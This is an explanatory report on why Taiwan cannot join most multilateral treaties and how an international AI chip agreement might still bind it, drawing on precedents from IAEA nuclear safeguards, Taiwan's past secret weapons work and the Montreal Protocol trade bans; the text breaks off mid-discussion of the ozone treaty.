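# Taiwan, the treaties it cannot join, and how an AI agreement could bind it

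## Why Taiwan cannot join most treaties, and why its chips matter to an AI agreement

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the coast of China, and its factories make most of the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. It has its own elected government, army and currency, but it has no seat at the United Nations and cannot join most multilateral treaties (treaties among many states). The People's Republic of China (PRC), the government in Beijing, claims the island as Chinese territory and opposes its entry wherever that would imply Taiwan is a state.

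That exclusion is a practical problem for any international agreement to limit or track AI chips. Such an agreement has to cover the factories of one firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and the government with legal power over most of those factories cannot sign. One draft treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, names Taiwan. Governments have faced similar problems with Taiwan's nuclear reactors, chemical industry, fishing fleet and trade, and have sometimes found a way around them.

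### Where AI chips come from

Published figures for Taiwan's share differ because they count different things. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026, updated 18 November), by the research group Epoch AI, provides the most relevant one. It reports that TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips and send the designs to TSMC. The main exception is the Chinese firm Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Huawei builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

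According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (May 2026), about 90% of the most advanced logic chips are made in Taiwan. These processors do the calculating in phones as well as data centres. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers every sort of chip that a specialist manufacturer makes to another firm's design, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chip production.

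Some of this production is moving. TSMC is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and the Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taipei said in February 2026 that moving 40% of chip capacity to the US was impossible. Even if American factories did meet 40% of US demand, the other 60% would still depend on plants abroad.

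An AI agreement may need inspectors at the factory, because chips are small and move around, and a chip missed there may never be found again. Inspectors could instead count chips where they end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so those two governments could in principle inspect about four-fifths of it on their own soil. But the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022) into China by the end of that year. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

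Other chokepoints in the supply chain lie in countries that can sign treaties. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features onto silicon. Restrictions on these machines would slow the construction of new factories but would have much less effect on machines already running in Taiwan. The memory also has to go to TSMC because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains, TSMC essentially controls CoWoS, the packaging process that joins memory and processor into one unit. Nearly every AI chip outside Huawei's supply chain is therefore finished at TSMC, which makes TSMC the easiest place to count them.

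### How a state joins a treaty

The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) describes the stages by which a state usually joins a multilateral treaty. The state first signs through its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, or someone with written authority from one of them. Signing normally obliges the state only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it ratifies. The government then seeks approval at home, often from its parliament, and passes any laws needed to carry out the treaty.

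Taiwan fails at the next stage, in which a state must send a formal document, the instrument of ratification, to an official or government called the depositary. A vote at home has no effect abroad until the state deposits this document. A state that never signed the treaty can instead deposit an instrument of accession, which has the same legal effect. The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding, usually once a set number of states have deposited their documents. Taiwan can complete every domestic step and still not be a party, as has happened with several human rights treaties.

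A treaty's depositary is meant to do clerical work, and must do it impartially. It keeps the original text, checks that each document is in proper form, tells the parties who has joined, and announces when the treaty has enough members to take effect. The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 550 treaties, and the Treaty Section of the UN's Office of Legal Affairs does the work for him.

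Many of those treaties are open to "all States", so somebody must decide whether an applicant is a state. Successive Secretaries-General said that this was beyond their competence, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). In December 1973 the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, decided that the Secretary-General "will follow the practice of the Assembly" and, where advisable, ask for its opinion first. For Taiwan, that practice is based on a 1971 vote that went against it. An older wording, the "Vienna formula", also works against Taiwan because it limits entry mainly to members of the UN and its specialised agencies.

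Drafters can open a treaty to participants other than states. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, admits some self-governing territories and international organisations. The choice of depositary also affects who can join. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has three depositaries, the British, Soviet (now Russian) and American governments, because its negotiators wanted everyone in but did not all recognise the same governments. The UN Secretary-General now refuses to share the role, but treaties negotiated outside the UN are customarily deposited with the state that hosted the conference, so an AI agreement need not involve the UN. Its drafters would still have to keep China in the agreement. China has its own chip industry and the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement that gained Taiwan's factories but lost China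 would leave a large gap in coverage.

### Resolution 2758

The government of the Republic of China (ROC), which is still Taiwan's constitutional name, lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and retreated to the island, but it kept China's UN seat for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which decided who should represent China at the UN. *Breaking Through the Challenges of Taiwan's International Engagement*, by the legal scholar Yu-Jie Chen (2023), quotes the key clause, which recognises Beijing's representatives as "the only lawful representatives of China to the United Nations". The resolution also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then the leader in Taipei, without using the word "Taiwan".

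Beijing holds that the resolution also settled the island's status. Its 2022 white paper on Taiwan says the question of China's representation was settled "once and for all", for "the whole country, including Taiwan". In Beijing's view, the resolution embodies the one-China principle: there is one China, the PRC is its sole legitimate government, and Taiwan belongs to it. The argument has some historical support, because in 1971 both governments claimed to be the government of a China that included Taiwan, and the Assembly was choosing between them.

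Taipei and Washington read the resolution as deciding only who holds China's seat. Taipei campaigns every year for a place in the UN system. The United States supports Taiwan's "robust, meaningful participation" there, but only in line with its own "one China" policy. Under that policy, it recognises the PRC as the government of China but does not accept Beijing's claim to the island. In 2021 Rick Waters, a senior State Department official, publicly accused Beijing of misusing the resolution to keep Taiwan out.

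The narrower reading of the 1971 resolution is legally stronger. In a February 2025 talk, *What Does the United Nations Say About Taiwan?*, Jacques deLisle, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, bases the case for it on the General Assembly's powers as well as the text. The Assembly is neither a legislature nor a court, so it cannot decide who owns a territory, and it would have exceeded its authority if it had tried to do so then. deLisle acknowledges that Beijing does not rely on the resolution alone. Beijing also says that the 180 or so states that have diplomatic relations with it all accepted the one-China principle. He calls that an exaggeration, because some of them took vaguer positions. Still, support for Beijing's position is growing, and a Lowy Institute count mentioned after the talk found that 119 states backed its claim to sovereignty over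 Taiwan.

UN officials have often sounded as if they agreed with Beijing. In 2007 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon refused Taiwan's ratification of a women's rights convention and wrote that the UN considers Taiwan "for all purposes to be an integral part" of the PRC. After the United States and other democracies objected, Ban promised to drop the phrase "Taiwan is a part of China", but the refusal stood. That year his office also returned Taiwan's application for UN membership. The Taipei Times reported that Ban then conceded that membership was "ultimately" for the member states to decide, but they never got to vote on the application.

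Two memoranda from the UN's lawyers, published in its legal yearbook for 2010, go further. One describes Taiwan as "a province of China with no separate status". The other denies that the "authorities" in "Taipei" are a government of any kind. Beijing cites this language as the UN's official legal opinion, but both memoranda addressed minor questions. One concerned a human rights report in which Nauru, then an ally of Taiwan, had thanked the ROC. Beijing objected to the name, and the lawyers answered that the UN reproduces members' documents as it receives them. The other concerned whether someone could use a Taiwanese passport to enter a UN meeting.

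Such opinions cannot settle Taiwan's status. A 1950 Secretariat memorandum had already concluded that the UN has no role in recognising states or governments, and in 1947 an Assistant Secretary-General had said that the Secretariat's legal views do not bind the UN's other organs. But the opinions do govern how UN staff act, and that largely decides the matter here, because the office that wrote them also receives treaty documents. It may return Taipei's documents even if Taipei has the better legal argument. Taipei cannot easily get around the office by joining the UN, since membership needs the approval of the Security Council, where the PRC has a veto.

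Beijing fights Taiwan's entry into treaties even on subjects as uncontroversial as public health, because membership affects Taiwan's claim to be a state. International law's customary test of statehood requires a territory, a population, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. In deLisle's view, Taiwan easily meets the first three requirements but is vulnerable on the fourth. Each treaty it joins strengthens its case on that requirement, and each refusal weakens it. Statehood matters because an attack on a state, or on something close to one, would breach the UN Charter, whereas Beijing could present force against a breakaway province as an internal matter. Beijing therefore has a reason to keep Taiwan out of an AI treaty even if Beijing likes every rule in the treaty.

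Neither side had changed its position by September 2026. Taiwan's vice foreign minister, Ger Baushuan, opened that year's campaign by arguing that the resolution does not mention Taiwan and concerns only China's representation, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion* (2026). As in earlier years, he planned to have friendly ambassadors send the Secretary-General a joint letter.

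### How Taiwan makes agreements anyway

Taiwan does sign ordinary treaties with the governments that recognise it, which numbered twelve in early 2025. Most are small states in the Pacific, the Caribbean and Latin America, and they matter more for their support at the UN than as partners in a chip agreement.

International bodies have also let Taiwan attend meetings when Beijing did not mind. Taiwan was an observer at the World Health Assembly from 2009 to 2016, and attended a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2013 as a guest called "Chinese Taipei". For most of that period the president was Ma Ying-jeou, with whom Beijing was willing to deal. The invitations stopped after Tsai Ing-wen, whose party Beijing distrusts, took office in 2016. Chen concludes that this kind of access depends on Beijing's goodwill and not on the organisations' own rules. If Taiwan's participation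 in an AI agreement depended on the same goodwill, it could end after the next election.

Taiwan's relations with the United States have a firmer legal basis. The United States switched its recognition to Beijing on 1 January 1979, and Congress responded that spring with the Taiwan Relations Act. Under the Act, American laws that refer to foreign countries or governments also apply to Taiwan. Official business goes through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), which is legally a private non-profit corporation but does the work of an embassy. Taiwan's counterpart is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) in Washington. The two offices sign agreements in place of their governments, and the State Department must send Congress the text of any agreement that AIT makes. Taiwan has similar unofficial offices in many other capitals.

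This machinery works well for two partners at a time, but wider arrangements tend to be looser. Taiwan and the United States set up the Global Cooperation and Training Framework in 2015, and Japan and Australia later joined. By 2023, it had brought officials and experts from 126 countries to its workshops. The Framework trains people but imposes no legal duties.

Any agreement that does create duties has to get through Taiwan's own politics. Voters elect a president, who appoints a premier to head the cabinet, the Executive Yuan. The parliament, the Legislative Yuan, has a single chamber of 113 members. Three parties matter in it:

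- The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), the party of Tsai and of the current president, Lai Ching-te, holds that Taiwan is already a sovereign country and that neither it nor the PRC is subordinate to the other.
- The Kuomintang (KMT), Ma's party, once ruled all of China. It stands by the ROC constitution and favours dialogue with Beijing on the basis that there is one China, which each side may interpret in its own way.
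- The Taiwan People's Party (TPP), which dates only from 2019, presents itself as a pragmatic alternative to both.

The elections of January 2024 gave Lai the presidency but left his party with 51 seats, against 52 for the KMT, eight for the TPP and two for independents. A bill needs 57 votes if every member turns up, so the cabinet cannot win a contested vote on an agreement without votes from at least one opposition party.

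## Nuclear inspections in Taiwan under a three-way agreement

Taiwan does not belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether governments are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, but IAEA inspectors have visited its nuclear sites for more than fifty years. They work under a 1971 agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States, often called INFCIRC/158 after its document number. This agreement is the closest precedent for sending international inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories.

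For much of the three-way agreement's first 17 years, Taiwan secretly worked towards the ability to build a nuclear bomb. IAEA inspectors helped uncover the work in the 1970s, a CIA informant exposed it in the 1980s, and American pressure stopped it both times.

### A treaty, a lost seat and an agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and must make an agreement with the IAEA that opens all its nuclear material to inspection. Specialists call this "full-scope safeguards", where "safeguards" means the system of inspections, records and cameras.

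Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. It lost the seat on 25 October 1971 and left the IAEA the same year. It had not yet concluded a full-scope safeguards agreement, according to a State Department assessment that the White House sent to Congress in January 2014.

Taiwan had older and narrower arrangements with its nuclear suppliers. Under a 1955 agreement on nuclear cooperation, the United States could inspect whatever it had sent to Taiwan. The two governments handed that job to the IAEA in 1964 through a three-way agreement, INFCIRC/72. The agency's Board of Governors approved a replacement, INFCIRC/158, in February 1971, and the three parties signed it in Vienna on 6 December, six weeks after the UN vote. The text still calls Taipei "the Government of the Republic of China". Some accounts confuse the two agreements. Taiwan's own regulator, the Nuclear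 Safety Commission, dates INFCIRC/158 to 1964 on its web page *IAEA*, but that is the year of the agreement it replaced.

In October 1969 the IAEA and Taiwan had also agreed on inspections at a single site, the Taiwan Research Reactor, which Taiwan was buying from Canada. That reactor later caused most of the trouble.

### What the 1971 agreement requires

The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out the terms. In section 2, Taipei promises not to use certain items "in such a way as to further any military purpose". The promise covers only items on a list called the Inventory, so the agreement's reach depends on how items are added to it.

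Under Sections 9 and 10 of the three-way agreement, the IAEA keeps one list of items subject to inspection for Taiwan and another for the United States. Taiwan's list began with everything already under inspection through the 1964 agreement. The two governments must jointly tell the agency about each new transfer from the United States, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The agency then has 30 days to list the item or explain that it cannot inspect it. The list also covers material and buildings associated with American items. For example, if the United States supplies a reactor, the list includes the reactor, any fuel Taiwan puts into it, the plutonium that forms in the fuel, and any building that holds these things. If Taiwan and the agency disagree about how much plutonium has formed, the agency's figure applies until they settle the matter. Taiwan may not move listed material into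 a new building until the agency has accepted the building.

Section 22 gives the IAEA the right to demand information and make inspections under the standard rules it used elsewhere at the time. Disputes go to arbitrators whose rulings bind all three parties. If one party refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint one instead. The agreement therefore gave Taiwan a legal forum for disputes with the agency and the United States at a time when it was losing access to most other legal forums.

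Under Section 23, if the Board finds a violation, it calls on the government concerned to correct it immediately. If the government does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board can use the penalties in the IAEA's statute, which include reporting the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency may also suspend inspections for as long as it cannot carry them out effectively.

At that point sections 6 and 7 provide a fallback. The United States kept its own right to inspect under the cooperation agreement but suspended it for items on the IAEA's list. If the Board decides, for any reason, that the agency can no longer vouch for an item, the item automatically comes off the list and the American right takes effect again. The agency may also give the United States its information about the item.

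The words "for any other reason" in section 7 matter as much as the provisions on cheating, because the most likely threat to the inspections was political. After Beijing took over the UN seat, the agency came under pressure to cut its remaining contacts with Taiwan. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr 1999), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records from that period, shows American officials worrying that a large new plant in Taiwan would need such constant and visible inspection that the agency might have to break off relations altogether. If it had, American inspectors could have taken over, so Beijing had little reason to push hard for the agency's removal.

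The agreement also left a large gap, because it covered only goods with some American connection, whereas the NPT calls for inspection of everything. Western governments filled the gap by arranging with Washington to treat other countries' exports as if they were American. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all did this, and their goods went onto the IAEA's list even if they never entered the United States. Their own rules required inspections wherever they sold nuclear equipment, and they had no other way to get inspectors into Taiwan. Taipei accepted the same treatment for everything on the island, which produced full-scope safeguards in practice, though for decades no text clearly obliged Taipei to accept them.

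### What inspectors found in the 1970s

Chiang Kai-shek, then Taiwan's president, wanted a nuclear bomb after the PRC began testing its own in the 1960s. In 1966 a Taiwanese historian with good contacts in the security services told the American embassy that Chiang was driving the effort. The following year the defence ministry proposed buying the means to make plutonium. Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Ta-you Wu, talked him out of it, and some in the military later called Wu a traitor.

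The military kept going by a less direct route. The Canadian reactor started up in April 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), a laboratory under military control. India used a reactor of the same model to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test a year later. This kind of reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel rods until chemists separate it out, a step known as reprocessing. The CIA estimated in November 1972 that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. It thought Taiwan wanted to be able to build and test a nuclear device, but doubted that Taiwan's leaders would decide to do so.

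The argument between Washington and Taipei was mostly about reprocessing. INER was building a small "hot lab" that could separate a little plutonium, and Taiwan kept trying to buy a larger plant abroad. In 1972 a German firm was ready to supply parts for one. Taiwan's atomic energy officials described the plant as small, but the State Department had information that it could process fifty tons of fuel a year. The United States objected in Taipei and Bonn, the West German foreign ministry put pressure on the firm, and the deal collapsed in February 1973. That November Taiwan's foreign minister told a visiting American team that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. By the summer of 1976 Taiwan was talking to European firms about reprocessing again.

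In mid-1976 the IAEA's head of safeguards, Rudolph Rometsch, inspected the research reactor and the buildings around it and came to suspect secret reprocessing. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) cites a March 1977 cable reporting that an inspector then found an exit in the cooling pool for used fuel that the agency's safeguards did not cover. Fuel rods could have left through it without the agency's knowledge, though inspectors had found no sign that any had. They blamed the gap on Taiwan's lack of cooperation rather than a flaw in their own system. American officials also learned of deceptive practices at the reactor.

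*Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997), from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, suggests that the IAEA did more than its legal position required. Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, so the IAEA set out to inspect every nuclear site on the island. It added cameras at the reactor, examined the used fuel and carefully checked Taiwan's declarations. The institute credits the IAEA with "a vital role" in discovering the secret work of that decade.

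The United States had to stop the work. In September 1976, after an American protest, Taipei promised it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Four months later the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. The new Carter administration decided promises were no longer enough. In March 1977 it told its ambassador to demand that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, end all work that could lead to weapons material, and place every present and future nuclear facility under its agreement with Washington. The State Department gave the embassy a draft of the reply it wanted from Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, who had led Taiwan since his father, Chiang Kai-shek, died in 1975.

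Chiang gave way in April, and Taiwan closed the hot lab and stopped the reactor. The official story was routine maintenance, so only a few people at INER knew the reason. The State Department's later cable *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) quotes one point of what it calls "our secret agreement". Taiwan would "terminate all fuel cycle activities" involving or leading to material usable in weapons, including the development of any ability to enrich uranium, which is the other main route to a bomb.

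These terms went well beyond the NPT, which forbids members without nuclear weapons from making them but lets them enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel under inspection. IAEA inspectors would have had no grounds to close a properly declared reprocessing plant, but Washington did because it had extracted a separate promise from Taiwan. It also got its own inspectors. A cable from the period, now in the National Archives, records that the United States would have "unlimited access" to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities "on a continuing basis".

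An American team used that access in the summer of 1978 and found research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, a possible method of enrichment. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, by then president, that another such case would make Washington consider ending nuclear exports. An export licence for more of Taiwan's power reactors was then pending. Vance accepted, however, that Taiwan had not deliberately tried to evade the agreement. An American intelligence briefing from about the same time found no evidence of a weapons programme, though it recommended a close watch on some of INER's projects.

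Chiang was angrier than the ambassador had ever seen him. He complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But within a week he wrote back that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing a nuclear weapon.

### The informant and the closure of the reactor

Taiwan had restarted the research reactor by then, with American consent, and used fuel was piling up beside it. The two governments had been discussing moving the fuel off the island since 1977, so that Taiwan would have none to reprocess. Canada agreed in April 1978 to pay to transport 470 fuel elements, according to the State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program*. The two governments did not agree on removing all of the fuel until June 1982. A later American memorandum, the National Security Archive's *Taiwan Research Reactor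 TRR Spent Fuel*, put the stock at about 2,000 rods, with the reactor adding 180 a year.

Some in Taiwan still wanted the option of using that fuel for a bomb. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), Taipei wanted to be able to produce a bomb but did not specifically intend to produce one. Its engineers would have had the materials, knowledge and facilities to build a device within a few months, presumably too quickly for Beijing or Washington to stop them.

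Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, was a CIA source. He has said that the agency approached him in 1982 and gave him a lie-detector test. According to the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, he then met its officers every two or three months near a Taipei night market and mostly told them what the government was buying for the programme. In January 1988 he disappeared with his family while on holiday, and the CIA brought him to the United States.

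American officials went to INER soon afterwards and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had begun work on the new reprocessing facility in 1987 and had not yet separated any plutonium there. That March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that American pressure had led Taiwan to stop building a secret plant that would have broken its commitments to the United States. Taipei denied planning to make nuclear weapons.

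This time Washington insisted that the research reactor close for good. It also had Taiwan dismantle the hot cell, and the Reagan administration got the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to sign another renunciation of weapons research. Taiwan also gave up the heavy water the reactor needed to run. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* includes several declassified cables from June 1988 about shipping the heavy water to the United States.

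### How much the inspections achieved

Neither Burr nor the Institute for Science and International Security credits the IAEA with finding the 1987 facility. The design of the 1971 agreement may partly explain this. A building goes onto the list when it holds listed equipment or material, so a reprocessing plant that has not yet received any fuel could stay off it. Inspectors who count fuel rods will notice when rods go missing, but they may learn nothing about a plant built to process those rods before it receives them. An informant can report the plant long before any rods go missing.

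Even so, the inspections made it hard to take fuel from the reactor unnoticed, and in 1976 and 1977 they gave Washington specific facts to put in front of Chiang. But they could not make him stop. In every episode that Burr documents, the United States made the demand, and it carried weight because Taiwan needed American fuel for its power stations, American weapons and American protection against the PRC. Burr (2007) concludes in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that protests to Taiwan's leader would have been less effective without that dependence.

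Taiwan's promises were unreliable despite its dependence. Taipei gave assurances in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and suspicious work came to light after each one. The results lasted only after the United States removed the physical means for such work by closing the reactor and taking away its heavy water. To do that, American officials first needed to know where to look, which they learned from inspectors, their own visiting teams and a spy.

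Burr also points out that Taiwan was a dictatorship under martial law in the 1970s, and Chiang could accept humiliating terms because the public never saw them. A president today would have to defend such terms before voters and a legislature that his party does not control.

Beijing's attitude also helped, because inspections that kept Taiwan from getting a bomb served its interests, whatever it thought of Taiwan's legal status. Its diplomats complained privately in 1976 that Washington was abetting Taiwan's nuclear ambitions, and American officials pressed Taipei hard partly because they wanted good relations with the PRC.

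### How the agreement outlived American recognition

In 1979 the United States stopped recognizing Taiwan's government, though both were parties to the three-way agreement with the IAEA. Inspections continued because the Taiwan Relations Act kept existing agreements in force. The 1971 text needed no amendment, and the IAEA did not have to decide anything about Taiwan's status.

The 1971 safeguards agreement remains in force because of its clause on duration. Under section 33, the safeguards last as long as the American agreement on nuclear cooperation, which section 1 defines to include any "new superseding agreement". An agreement signed in 1972 replaced the original cooperation agreement of 1955. When the 1972 agreement was about to expire, AIT and TECRO, the two unofficial offices, signed another on 20 December 2013 and declared it a superseding agreement in the sense of the 1971 text.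 The IAEA therefore still applies safeguards under an agreement with the "Republic of China", while the American agreement that keeps those safeguards in force refers only to "the authorities represented by TECRO".

The arrangement's one obvious weakness is that any of the three parties, including the IAEA, can end the 1971 agreement with six months' notice. Safeguards would still continue on plutonium and certain other material already produced. No party has ended the agreement.

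### The 2014 nuclear agreement and Taiwan's place in the NPT

Governments still disagree about whether the NPT binds Taiwan. When Beijing joined the treaty in 1992, it called Taipei's ratification "illegal". Taipei disagrees, and its regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, says in its *Introduction* that Taiwan "remains committed" to the NPT. The United States regards Taiwan as bound by the treaty's obligations for states without nuclear weapons, and also by the 1972 convention against biological weapons.

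The American legal position was weaker than it sounds. In the assessment sent to Congress with the new agreement, the State Department conceded that Taiwan had "no apparent legal obligation" to accept full-scope safeguards, apart from Taiwan's own view of its duties under the NPT. The existing agreements covered the Canadian reactor and American-supplied goods. Safeguards on everything else depended on Taiwan's consent and on the practice of treating foreign equipment as American.

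The 2014 agreement was partly meant to make this practice a duty. It requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in Taiwan, and it treats all nuclear material and equipment on the island as though the United States had supplied it. No such material or equipment may enter Taiwan or be made there unless both sides first agree in writing. Article 7 bans enrichment and reprocessing, but Taiwan may send used fuel to France for reprocessing. The separated plutonium can come back only if Washington agrees. The agreement turned much of what Chiang had accepted in secret in 1977 into a published obligation that Congress could review.

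The agreement also describes the old fallback in more detail. If the IAEA stops inspecting for any reason, the two sides must immediately arrange something equivalent, with or without the agency. Until they do, AIT may examine the design of facilities, demand records, and send in inspectors with access to all the places and data they need to account for the material. TECRO can object to particular inspectors, but not unreasonably. If Taiwan seriously violates the agreement or sets off a nuclear device, the United States can end cooperation and require the return of what it supplied. Either side may withdraw on a year's notice, but the main restrictions stay in force for as long as the material remains in Taiwan.

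Meanwhile, the inspections had become more thorough. After discovering Iraq's hidden weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared work as well as check what a government has declared. States accept it by signing their own protocols, which Taiwan could not do. The agency's head of safeguards therefore wrote to Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council on 25 March 1998 to propose the same measures, and the council's chairman accepted by letter on 26 June. Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first to which the IAEA applied them. The 2014 agreement made the measures a condition for the material and equipment it covers.

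The wider access addresses the weakness that the 1987 facility exposed. By the time of the 2014 agreement, the IAEA had repeatedly reported no sign that Taiwan was diverting declared material or had undeclared material or activities. Each time, it concluded that all nuclear material on the island remained in peaceful use. Taiwan depended on the United States for its security throughout those years, so this record cannot show how well inspections would work without that dependence. The inspections continue, and in December 2025 Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission listed routine and unannounced visits among its dealings with the IAEA.

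## Ozone and chemical weapons treaties that restrict trade with non-parties

Some treaties affect Taiwan even though it has not signed them, because they require members to restrict trade with countries that have not joined. Two have directly affected Taiwanese industry. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and controls trade in their ingredients.

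The Montreal Protocol lets its members exempt a non-party from its trade restrictions if the non-party follows its rules. They never exempted Taiwan, but Taiwan phased out ozone-depleting chemicals anyway, and several important trading partners found other grounds for trading with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption. By 2007, its trade rules had left the PRC as the only acknowledged foreign supplier of certain chemicals that Taiwan's chip industry uses, and no outside inspectors were checking how Taiwan used them.

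### How the ozone trade bans work

The best-known ozone-destroying chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, in aerosol cans and for cleaning electronics. If only members of the Montreal Protocol had cut production, factories elsewhere could have supplied their customers. Article 4 of the protocol therefore restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the protocol's secretariat, publishes the full rules in *Article 4*.

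From 1990 each member had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals, including the main CFCs, from "any State not party to this Protocol". From 1993 it also had to ban exports to such states. Members agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those too. They also had to study whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which could have covered circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Under the same article, members must discourage exports of the relevant technology and give no new subsidies for exporting plants that make the chemicals. As members added chemicals to the treaty, they added matching trade bans.

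Under the exception in paragraph 8, members may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it is "in full compliance" with the phase-out limits and it has submitted data to show this. The non-party must also comply with Article 4 itself, which means applying the trade bans to other non-parties.

Taiwan could meet the technical conditions, but paragraph 8 also refers to the applicant as a "State" and leaves the decision to a meeting where the PRC has a seat.

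### Taiwan's attempt in Copenhagen

The members met in Copenhagen in November 1992, shortly before the export ban began, and adopted a temporary shortcut to exemption. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, any non-party state that declared its compliance and sent in its data by 31 March 1993 would be provisionally exempt from the export bans until the next annual meeting.

Taiwan seems to have tried to get its own figures accepted at the same meeting. UNEP's *Report of the Fourth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992) lists the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), the state-founded Taiwanese laboratory that TSMC grew out of, among the non-governmental observers. According to the report, which names neither speaker, an observer announced a 30% cut in CFCs "in one area of one country" and asked for its data to go to the members. A delegate objected that the area was a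 province of his country. He said the treaty already bound it because his country was a member, and that the local authorities should send their figures to the national government. British files from the following months describe a deadlock over Taiwan and a public statement by the Taiwanese at Copenhagen, so the observer was almost certainly from Taiwan and the delegate from the PRC.

British diplomats had been looking for a quieter solution and had discussed two options with other governments on the sidelines of the meeting. The members could take a formal decision under their general power to further the treaty's purposes, or reach an informal understanding about what Article 4 meant. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a letter from Britain's foreign ministry to its diplomats in Brussels, says Taiwan's public statement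 ended any hope of persuading Beijing to go along.

The members did not need Beijing's agreement, because their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. But Hogwood, an official in the ministry's environment department, predicted in a 1993 minute, *Montreal Protocol*, that they would not hold such a vote. British environment officials called China's participation "the jewel in the crown" of the treaty, and several European governments wanted any solution to be acceptable to Beijing. Hogwood later wrote that other governments were unlikely to confront China and risk its leaving the protocol.

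In 1993, UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended the temporary exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which were completing ratification of an amendment, and confirmed that the trade bans applied to all other non-parties. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists the later uses of the exception, and no title on the list names Taiwan. Most of the decisions concern states that had yet to ratify one of the treaty's amendments, so in practice the exception mainly served governments that were free to join but late in doing so.

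Hong Kong's case shows how much depended on having a recognised state behind the application. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office noted in 1993 that Hong Kong, then a British colony, also wanted to submit data to escape the trade bans. British officials were checking what data it needed and whether it complied. Only Beijing could do that for Taiwan, on terms that Taipei rejected.

### Why trade with Taiwan continued

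Several governments avoided the problem by reading the treaty literally. Article 4 restricts trade with any "State not party", so on this reading the bans do not cover trade with Taiwan if a government does not recognise it as a state. The United States and Japan had adopted this reading, according to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Points to make*, a speaking note for British diplomats. Britain wanted to adopt it too, to protect Hong Kong's CFC trade with Taiwan and some British-owned plants on the island.

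Barrett, the ministry's lawyer, called the reading legitimate but "rather literal" in *Montreal Protocol* (1993), and thought it did not fully fit the treaty's environmental aims. She also warned that if Taiwan counted as a non-party, trade with it might face an "unliftable ban", since only the members could lift the ban and they could not agree on how.

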